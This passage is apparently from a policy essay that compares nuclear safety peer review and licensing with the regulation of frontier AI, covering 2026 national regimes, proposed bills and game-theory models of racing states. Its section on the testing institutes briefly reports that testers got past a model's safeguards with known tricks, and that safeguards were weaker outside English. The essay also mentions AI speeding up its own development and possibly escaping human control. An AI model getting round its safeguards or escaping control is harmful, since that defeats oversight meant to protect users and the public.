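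The latest mission ran from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the IAEA delivered its report in May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric HQ Inspection Starts over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026) reported that the authority's inspectors entered Chubu Electric's headquarters on the day the reviewers began work. The company had selected data to make the strongest earthquake expected at its Hamaoka plant look weaker, which could have saved it money on earthquake-proofing. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) adds that the authority had broadly approved the company's figure in 2023 and learned of the fraud only through an outside tip-off in February 2025.

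The reformed regulator, which two IRRS teams had praised, had therefore accepted false evidence about the kind of hazard that should have worried it most. It would be unfair to blame the reviewers, because the approval came after the 2020 visit and they do not audit a company's data. The case suggests that detection may come from insiders, who may know about a fraud for years before any foreign expert has reason to suspect it. The 2007 team had commended a Japanese scheme that let nuclear workers report wrongdoing directly to the regulator. By then the scheme had brought in 36 reports, some of which exposed falsified data at TEPCO.

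During the 2026 mission, the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC also complained that the Nuclear Regulation Authority had taken in growing numbers of staff on secondment from companies it regulates, and that some of them worked in its licensing departments (*The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence*, 2026). CNIC conceded that these staff were a small part of a workforce of 1,064, and that the rules barred them from handling their own employer's business. Secondment brings in knowledge that a regulator needs, but it can make people reluctant to offend a company they will return to. Any regulator of frontier AI would probably face the same trade-off, since most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies.

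### Whether compulsory follow-up would have changed the outcome

Japan had not hosted a follow-up mission by March 2011, when the 2007 findings were 44 months old. A follow-up normally comes two to four years after the first mission, so if a treaty had required one, it would have taken place between June 2009 and June 2011, possibly after the accident.

An early follow-up would have left Japan about 20 months to act before the accident. The reviewers would presumably have found inspections unchanged, roles still unclear and severe-accident measures still voluntary. Rewriting the inspection law would have taken too long, judging by the four years it took after 2016 under a government that wanted the reform. Some emergency preparations were much faster. On 30 March 2011, 19 days after the tsunami, NISA told every operator to take immediate measures against a total loss of power or cooling.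 Such measures include mobile generators and pumps. If NISA had given the same order in 2009 and operators had stored the equipment out of the water's reach, the accident might well have been less severe.

But the reviewers could not have made NISA do it. They had only suggested that it continue its work on severe accidents, and NISA could have replied that it was doing so. Their advice also didn't cover TEPCO's tsunami estimate. Compulsory follow-up would have improved the odds a little, mainly because the findings would have embarrassed the government if they had become public. A large improvement would also have required more specific advice in 2007 and somebody with the power to set a deadline.

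### The attempt to make the rules binding, 2011 to 2015

Russia and Switzerland drew a similar conclusion. Soon after the accident, Hibbs recounts, they proposed making IAEA peer reviews and safety standards compulsory, and the agency put forward similar ideas. China, India and the United States rejected these proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty. All three had large nuclear industries or plans for one, so a compulsory system without them would have missed many of the reactors it was meant to cover.

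In December 2013, Switzerland proposed a narrower change. It wanted to amend Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers design and construction, to set safety targets for both new and existing reactors. Few states objected in principle to the targets for new plants, but states disagreed about the targets for existing ones. European governments overwhelmingly supported the amendment. They had made their operators upgrade plants continually, at a time when regulated monopolies could pass the cost on to customers. The United States relied more on cheaper measures that its industry and regulators considered effective. American experts acknowledged that many older units might have to close if the treaty required major rebuilding.

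Commercial rivalry complicated the matter. Reactor makers had met similar safety goals with different designs. In a severe accident, the American AP1000 is supposed to keep molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a "core catcher" outside the vessel. Hibbs reports that manufacturers urged their governments to ensure that no new rule favoured a competitor's design.

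The parties debated the proposal for eight days in April 2014 without agreement and called a special conference for February 2015. By the time it met, the opponents had ensured that a non-binding statement would replace the amendment. The amendment would have been difficult to pass even without American opposition, because it needed a two-thirds majority and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties.

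The parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. Under its principles, designers of new plants should aim to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid large or early releases of radioactive material. Operators of existing plants should have them reassessed regularly and make reasonably practicable improvements in good time. National rules should take the IAEA's standards into account. States agreed to cover these principles in their reports, which gives reviewers more specific points to ask about. France's nuclear regulator still considered the result a setback because it did not change the parties' legal obligations.

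Opponents of compulsory technical rules had a serious argument. They warned that some nuclear states would stay out of a treaty with such rules, and a strict treaty that loses its most important members may protect people less than a mild one that keeps them. But this argument is hard to separate from the interests of states that wanted to keep old reactors running. Governments considering binding rules for AI should expect the same difficulty once developers have built expensive systems that a new rule would force them to change, so it would be easier to agree on the rules beforehand.

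### Operators who are hostages of one another

Some nuclear reviews have more force behind them, and the strongest came from industry. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. On this view, a well-run company has a selfish reason to care about a badly run company hundreds of miles away.

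Shared fate is not enough, because each company would prefer the others to pay for safety. INPO makes it harder for a company to leave safety to the others. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, spend about two weeks at a plant and grade it from 1 to 5. The utilities' mutual insurer considers the grade when setting premiums. INPO also reports to chief executives, who learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's. Because rivals have seen the grades, a chief executive can't ignore a poor one as easily as a plant manager can bury a list of recommendations.

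At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised management for years with little success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its corporate leadership, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees argued that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's backing. Peach Bottom supports this view, since INPO's pressure worked there only after the NRC had closed the plant.

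INPO also missed damage that had built up over years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did the NRC. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

Operators worldwide copied the idea after Chernobyl and founded WANO in 1989. TEPCO was a member, but WANO's reviews did not prevent the Fukushima accident. Before 2011, reviewers concentrated on how staff ran a plant and paid little attention to its design or to extreme natural hazards. WANO has since widened its reviews and now conducts them about every four years instead of every six. However, its members answer to many different regulators, so it cannot count on an authority like the NRC to back it up.

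Fukushima is strong evidence that an accident at one nuclear operator harms the others. Every Japanese reactor had shut down by May 2012, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong, and Germany decided to give up nuclear power. Fukushima is equally strong evidence that knowing about this shared risk does not make a company act, since TEPCO had as much to lose as anyone. American utilities also had an advantage that frontier developers lack. In 1979 most held regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching another utility to run its plant better.

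### Reviews that European law requires

The European Union put into law much of what the Convention's parties refused. A 2014 directive gives member states the safety objective of preventing accidents and avoiding early or large releases, which is very close to the objective in the Swiss proposal. The objective applies in full to plants licensed after the directive entered into force. For older plants, it serves as a reference for making reasonably practicable improvements in good time, so states do not have to close every plant that falls short.

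The same directive requires a topical peer review at least every six years. National regulators choose one technical subject, each state assesses its own plants on it, and experts from the other states examine the results. The first review, in 2017 and 2018, covered ageing equipment, and the second, which began in 2023, covered fire protection. The narrow subject lets reviewers compare the same equipment and practices across countries in more detail than a six-day general review of a regulator allows. States must publish the main results and follow up on the findings. They must also invite an international review of their whole regulatory system at least once every ten years, a duty that Malta's ten-year rule puts into national law.

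A state that refused to take part would be breaking EU law, and the European Commission could take it to the Court of Justice. This improves on the IAEA's system, where a government can decline to invite reviewers. The reviewers' technical advice still does not bind the state, which must take "appropriate" measures but has some freedom to decide what those are. The arrangement also depends on a court and a body of shared law that member states had accepted long before, for reasons that had little to do with reactors, whereas China and the United States have no such court in common.

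### Where outside review has no hold

In March 2022, Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, which has six reactors and is Europe's largest nuclear power plant. The IAEA has kept experts there since September 2022. They give outsiders a far closer view than an ordinary peer review does, although the occupiers have sometimes refused them access to parts of the site. The United Nations General Assembly demanded in July 2024 that Russia return the plant to Ukraine's control, but Russia had not done so when the Convention's parties met in April 2026. On the four-part test, detection at Zaporizhzhia is unusually good, but correction has failed. Russia was also one of the two states that had proposed compulsory peer reviews in 2011, so a government's support for stricter rules is a poor guide to how it will behave when those rules constrain it.

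Iran is outside the Convention, so it owes the parties no report and they have no meeting at which to question it.

In China the difficulty is that the number of reactors the regulator had to supervise almost doubled between the 2016 IRRS mission and the next one. Keeping up requires many more experienced inspectors, who take years to train. Reviewers can tell the government that the regulator needs more staff but cannot hire them, and when visits are far apart, a shortage could last for years before a foreign team sees it.

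Peer review also depends on a sound regulator staying sound. The NRC has trained and advised regulators all over the world, but it has come under pressure from its own government. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit significant regulations to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its approach to low doses of radiation, and finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. In June he dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

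The administration argued that an excessively cautious regulator had held back nuclear power for decades. This argument has some merit, since delay does harm too, and a deadline does not oblige the NRC to approve an unsafe design. But a commissioner who can lose the job at any time has a reason to avoid unwelcome decisions. Other parties to the Convention can ask the United States how it keeps regulation separate from promotion, as Article 8 requires, when the White House is doing both, but they cannot reinstate a commissioner or change a deadline.

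### What the defenders can show

Defenders of peer review can fairly object that critics judge it by the wrong standard. The IAEA described the IRRS in 2007 as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another. By that standard it has a respectable record. Japan gave its inspectors free access after the 2016 mission. Sweden's regulator hired staff after other states had pressed it on expertise. A regulator's self-assessment may also lead to repairs that never appear in the review team's findings, because the regulator made them before the visit.

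In each of these successes, the government already wanted to improve, and the reviewers helped it see what to do or gave officials an argument for more money. That help is valuable, and probably cheap for what it achieves. But the cases that matter most for frontier AI are those in which a government does not want to act, and the nuclear record in such cases gives little reason for optimism.

Hibbs judged that the Convention may well have raised safety standards worldwide, but that its success "can't really be quantified". One reason is that severe accidents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 400 reactors, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a severe accident in any year. The expected number of accidents in ten years is 0.8, and the chance of having none is about 45 per cent. If peer review halves the risk, the chance of having none rises to about 67 per cent. A decade without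 an accident would therefore be only one and a half times as likely if peer review halved the risk as if it had no effect, so it would be little evidence either way.

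## Whether the states that matter license frontier AI, and who could review them

Peer review requires an existing regulator. When foreign teams came to Tokyo and Seoul, they could read the rules and watch inspectors at work. As of December 2026, no state that hosts a frontier developer legally requires a company to get a safety licence before training a frontier model. The coverage condition therefore fails, though some states are much closer to meeting it than others.

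### Where frontier AI is developed

The United States and China matter most. Companies based there develop most of the most advanced models, outside British jurisdiction, according to the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in France.

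Computing power is in much the same places. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in their dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and companies have added a great deal of computing power since.

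The country where a reactor stands licenses it, but a model may fall under several governments because its developer can have its headquarters in one state, its data centre in another and its customers everywhere. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that each government oversee training within its territory and training by companies based there. Two governments could then be responsible for the same training run, and each could assume that the other is in charge. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI trained a model there, an American licence could still bind the company, but American inspectors would need Emirati consent to enter the building.

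Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make coverage harder. The best ones are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by months rather than years. If an American regulator refuses to license a model because it is too good at breaking into banks, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable one eight months later, the refusal has given the banks eight months to repair their software. That could help a lot, but the protection is temporary. Coverage therefore has to include the states whose developers are close behind the leaders, and publishing weights needs a licence most of all because nobody can reverse it.

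### The United States: clearance without a statute

No American federal law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, which stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later the Department of Commerce applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that both models went offline worldwide for 18 days.

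On 26 June, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, calls this a licensing system in all but name. That is partly right, because the government now decides when a model may reach the public. But a company that applies to the NRC can read the rules before it starts building, whereas the administration did not publish the framework for reviewing frontier models that it completed in August. Only the participating companies know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional had complained earlier, in *What Should Be Done*, that even the administration did not seem to know what standards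 a company would have to meet.

Secret rules would prevent peer review, because a foreign team visiting Washington could not judge whether officials were right to clear GPT-5.6 without knowing what requirements it had to meet. The Center for American Progress is more worried about abuse, such as a president delaying one company's model while approving a friend's. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

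Although the US has no AI licensing law, the June episode shows that its government can take a released model offline, at least when the model runs on the developer's own servers.

Alongside this power, the administration relies on voluntary pledges. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a four-point pact on audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Brundage et al. (2026) warned in January that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims. Good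 auditors would help with that, but an auditor hired by a company cannot refuse it a licence.

The closest thing the United States has to a technical regulator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a testing unit in the Department of Commerce. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a struggling office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now filling in. The office has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

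Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that three senior officials were to move there and report to the president's science and cyber advisers. The arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the separation that Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires, because a White House that promises continued American leadership in AI promotes the technology. Still, some observers think being close to the president could bring the centre money and influence, and they may be right.

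### What California and New York require

American states have gone further than Congress, mostly by requiring documentation from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Better algorithms can allow a capable model to be trained with fewer operations than that. Companies covered by these duties must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no one the power to block a model's release.

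New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to publish a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Placing the office there is an advantage because the department's job is to regulate, not to promote AI.

Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too. But according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, none of the three states requires a company's safety practices to be adequate for the risk. A company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, whereas a nuclear operator can't choose its own standard.

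### The European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The European Union has the most developed statute. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of any model that poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to train or release it. Since August 2026, however, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models itself and requiring developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

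These powers cover any model on the European market, including American and Chinese ones. The Commission could make a company withdraw a model from Europe but could not stop it from training the next one in Texas. The Commission is also not fully independent, because it funds computing centres for European AI developers while it regulates their products.

China comes closest to a legal licence, though for a narrower purpose. Rules issued in 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if its public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies wait for the filing to go through before they launch, and the administration can suspend a service. The rules don't apply to training, or to systems that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they leave out most internal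 deployment. Much of the assessment concerns political content, and a model could pass that part even if it were very good at designing pathogens.

Chinese officials have begun to address larger dangers. TC260, a national standards committee, wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework says AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and warns that the speed and direction of the technology might escape human foresight and control. It gives guidelines for developing and using AI but does not create a licence, and it makes promoting innovation the top priority. The Cyberspace Administration is separate from the industry ministry, but both answer to the Communist Party's leadership.

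The United Kingdom has an excellent testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but no frontier AI law. AISI, founded in 2023, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that this does not guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, learns of incidents, or prevails when it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment and insufficient controls on training and internal use. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not wish to impose requirements on developers.

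| | Permission before training (or construction) | Permission before release (or operation) | Main legal duties | Who can stop it | Separate from promoters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plant | Yes | Yes | Prove safety, accept inspection, report incidents | National regulator | The Convention requires it |
| United States, federal | No | Not in law, but in practice since June 2026 | None specific to frontier AI; companies make voluntary pledges | Department of Commerce, through export controls | No |
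| California, SB 53 | No | No | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can seek fines | Yes, but no licensing power |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | Publish a framework, report incidents | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can seek fines | Yes, but no licensing power |
| European Union, AI Act | No | No | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission, within the EU market | No |
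| China, 2023 rules | No | In practice, for many services to the Chinese public | Pass a security assessment, file the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration | Partly |
| United Kingdom | No | No | None specific to frontier AI | Nobody under an AI law | No regulator exists |

### Proposals for a real licence

A government that wanted to license frontier AI would have to choose which activities to license. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the work into acquiring hardware, training and deployment, and shows how each could have its own licence. For example, Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A licence for deployment alone would come too late if spies had already stolen the weights from a badly protected site. Belfield would introduce licensing gradually, starting with a duty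 to notify the government of a planned training run. Developers would next have to argue in writing that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they would need the regulator's approval, as some governments already require for rocket launches.

The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the national testing institutes into regulators with such powers. Its paper, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes one licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, another for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a third for applications that build on licensed models. A data centre at the data-centre limit would take about three years (10⁸ seconds) to complete a training run large enough to need a licence. The limit would therefore cover sites long before they could train a frontier model quickly, but it would also cover many harmless ones, because about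 a hundred of Nvidia's leading chips from 2023 exceed it. A new regulator with few inspectors would be better off with a higher limit.

ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving other AI systems. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development, so a strict version of this ban would stop work already under way at leading companies.

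*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three American bills that are closer to becoming law, though none is close. All three would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most like a nuclear licence, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking. Under the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public deployment. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. That power is the closest to the hold points in reactor construction, because officials could slow a developer down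 before a dangerous model exists. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which the newsletter rightly describes as a very long wait. The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

The choice of the Department of Commerce needs more justification than it has received. The department has AI expertise, but its main job is to help American business. The United States made a similar choice with nuclear power by having the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate reactors. Congress abolished that commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. ControlAI's American proposal would avoid the problem by setting up an independent agency outside the department.

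*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy paper that names no author, borrows from nuclear regulation but does not propose a licence or specify who could order a company to stop. It would have federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and attach safeguards to each level. The agencies would publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to facilities and models, as in bank and nuclear supervision. Companies would face penalties for hiding risks or recklessly ignoring them, mainly in military and intelligence work. Resident examiners would still give foreign reviewers something to inspect, which a voluntary pledge does not.

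Congress has not agreed on an approach either. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would have overridden state AI laws, whereas the three newer bills leave stronger state laws in place. In October Senator Maria Cantwell outlined six principles for legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Any American licensing requirement would also have to survive in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines challenges based on free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, and concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers draft it carefully.

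### What the testing institutes do together

The obvious candidates for peer reviewers are the public institutes that test AI models. In September 2024 Belfield listed the members of their international network as the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, Kenya took part as a member, but Germany and Italy did not. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

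In their first joint exercise, in 2024, the institutes ran the same kinds of test on Llama 3.1, a large open-weight model from Meta, to see whether they would get the same results. Small differences in how they set up the tests changed the results. This would matter to a regulator because, if a licence depends on a score, the same model could pass in one country and fail in another.

In the second exercise, the institutes put harmful requests to two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes also used an AI model to grade the answers, but its grades sometimes differed from those of human graders, so people still had to check them. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

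In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. The American team used publicly known tricks to get past the Anthropic model's built-in safeguards in most cases, but neither institute could block its release.

Testing models is closer to an OSART mission than to an IRRS mission, because it examines the product rather than the regulator. Testers try to find out what a model can do and how easily a user can misuse it. Someone reviewing a regulator asks whether officials can enter a company's premises, whether they have ever refused an application, and what happened when a powerful company objected. An institute could be excellent at testing models without having any experience of reviewing regulators.

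Most of the institutes could not review one another as regulators because few of them regulate anything. AISI has no licensing role, while CAISSI tests models for its government but leaves the decisions to other officials. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, and a review of its work could begin now. Belfield hopes the network will grow in stages into an international agency, starting with joint evaluations and later monitoring whether states keep to common safeguards. The joint evaluations would give the agency shared methods, but its members would first have to pass domestic laws worth monitoring.

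### Few developers, few reviewers

The concentration of the AI industry makes agreement easier. Belfield expected that regulators would need to watch only 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. Several steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three firms, whereas each controlled nuclear good in his comparison had between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If the United States and China both licensed frontier AI, they would cover nearly all of its leading developers. The Convention on Nuclear Safety needed 37 states with nuclear plants to reach similar coverage. Belfield's argument assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous computing power, and he concedes that better algorithms would weaken it.

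The same concentration leaves very few people qualified to review a regulator. The IAEA can choose reviewers from dozens of countries that have regulated reactors for decades. A reviewer of an American AI regulator would need to know how frontier developers work, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers or have recently left them. Smith observed in 2024 that AI expertise was concentrated in industry and universities and lacking in the federal government. Other governments have even less of this expertise.

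Britain is the best-qualified outside reviewer because its AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years. But the institute relies on American companies to give it access voluntarily. If a British team wrote a harsh report on the American regulator, those companies might give the institute less access afterwards. The British government would also have wider reasons not to offend the US government.

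China has the developers, and so the experts, to review American regulation properly, and the United States could review China's in return, but neither is likely to allow this soon. Nuclear history is more encouraging than one might expect, since Russia sat in the same review group as Sweden in 2026 and a former British chief inspector led a team into China. However, learning how a Chinese reactor keeps its core cool gives a visitor little military advantage, while learning how an American developer tests its models for hacking ability, and where its safeguards fail, would be valuable to an intelligence service.

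Reviewers also behave differently when there are only two main players. In a group of 14, a state that criticises another's regulator will face questions from a dozen others, most of which have no reason to retaliate. If the United States and China reviewed mainly each other, each would expect its criticism to be returned at the next meeting. They might agree to be lenient or, when relations were bad, treat every finding as an accusation. Under the Convention's consensus rule, either could strike out whatever it disliked.

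Including states without frontier developers would help peer review. Nuclear reviews already include states without reactors. Countries such as Singapore, Japan and Canada could pool their experts into teams large enough to review either power. These experts could practise on open-weight models, which are only months behind the frontier and can be studied without a company's permission.

Nobody has yet run a mature licensing authority for frontier AI, and testing models would not teach reviewers how to judge a regulator, so for the first review missions governments could borrow people who have regulated banks, medicines or reactors. They know how a regulator starts to give way to a company and which files to ask for. They would need AI specialists to help judge whether the tests the regulator relied on were sound.

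## Whether competing states would license strictly

Suppose that the United States and China both license frontier AI, and an American developer applies to train a model that should speed up the developer's own research. The regulator wants four more months to check whether the previous model behaves as well in ordinary use as it does in tests. The United States loses little by waiting if China would demand the same of its own developers. Otherwise, the delay gives Chinese developers four months to catch up, and one of them may build an equally dangerous model anyway. Given the same test results, an American official could therefore reasonably refuse the licence if China would refuse too, and grant it if China would not.

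Rivalry therefore gives a state less to gain and more to lose by refusing a license. A government that fears falling behind may also write weak conditions into its licensing rules.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows how this can trap both governments. Each state decides whether to license strictly or laxly without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better. State A's payoff comes first.

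| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| State A is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State A is lax | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by being strict and 4 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being strict and 2 by being lax. A does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose to be lax and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

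Now suppose that other countries always find out when a state is lax, and that the state then loses an amount *r* in trust, trade or votes. A lax state now gets 4 − *r* against a strict rival and 2 − *r* against a lax one, while a strict state still gets 3 and 1. Strictness is the better choice against either rival only if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is 0.8, a lax state gets 3.2 or 1.2, which is still more than a strict state gets. If *r* is 1.5, a lax state gets 2.5 or 0.5, so both states do better to be strict.

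Peer review is supposed to impose this penalty, but reviewers don't always notice lax licensing. If they notice it one time in four, the expected penalty is only a quarter of *r*, so *r* has to be greater than 4. Reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety are also confidential, which keeps *r* low.

The embarrassment of being lax may also shrink when every state is lax, since a lax government is badly placed to criticise another. Suppose *r* is 1.5 for a state that is lax alone but 0.5 when both are lax. A state facing a strict rival then does better by being strict (3 against 2.5), but a state facing a lax rival does better by being lax (1 against 1.5). Embarrassment can therefore keep states licensing strictly if both already do, but it can't get them to start.

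States have another reason to be strict if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to be strict as long as the other is, and to be lax forever after a breach. A state that breaks the promise gains 1 at once (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Neither state gains by breaking the promise if, after each round, there is at least an even chance of another. But this requires each state to see what the other has done. It also fails if a government believes that the first country to build much more capable AI will win for good, because that government expects no later rounds in which to be punished for its breach.

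### When being lax alone does not pay

The game changes if a state that is lax alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because the model it rushes is likely to harm the state itself. Each state then does best by matching its rival. Both would prefer to be strict together, but each needs some assurance that the other will be strict. With these payoffs, a state should be strict if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be strict.

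Peer review is much more useful in this game because it needs no penalty. If credible reviewers find that the rival's regulator refuses dangerous applications, their report alone can make strict licensing the sensible choice.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma of this second kind because the technology is so dangerous. Another paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But *The Manhattan Trap* also argues that when a state believes its survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs. By that reasoning, the harm to a state's reputation from a bad review would be too small to resolve a prisoner's dilemma.

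Nuclear power resembles the trust dilemma, or an even easier problem. Most countries use their nuclear electricity at home, so a state with strict reactor safety rules loses little when its neighbour is lax. The lax state's own people would be the first to suffer from an accident, and operators everywhere would share the political damage. Rivalry did matter in the export market, where reactor makers lobbied to keep the failed amendment of 2015 from favouring a competitor's design.

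AI is harder to classify because the answer depends on how dangerous a government thinks it is. In the race studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, a player who chooses the unsafe option gets 2.4 per round against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. A safe player gets 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Two unsafe players therefore do better in a round than two safe ones, so without further risk there is no dilemma, a situation game theorists call Deadlock.

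Each unsafe player bears its own risk of losing everything, and that risk builds up over the race. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe get 59 each, while two who are always unsafe get 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint safety is therefore better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 per cent. Two governments that agree about everything else will disagree about whether racing leaves both sides better off if one puts the risk at 2 per cent and the other at 30 per cent.

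The experiment's main finding, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is unwelcome news for licensing, since every country but one is behind.

A licensing decision is also more likely to concern a small concession, such as waiving two months of extra testing or accepting a safeguard that works 95 per cent of the time when the regulator had asked for 99, than a choice between safety and disaster. Each concession adds a little risk and brings a visible gain, so the incentives are those of a prisoner's dilemma, even if the concessions add up to a risk no government would have accepted at the start. The trust dilemma probably fits a few decisions, such as whether to let AI systems improve other AI systems with little human control, where a failure could ruin the state that allowed it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, similarly treats capability races as prisoner's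 dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma.

### How competition changed one company's promise

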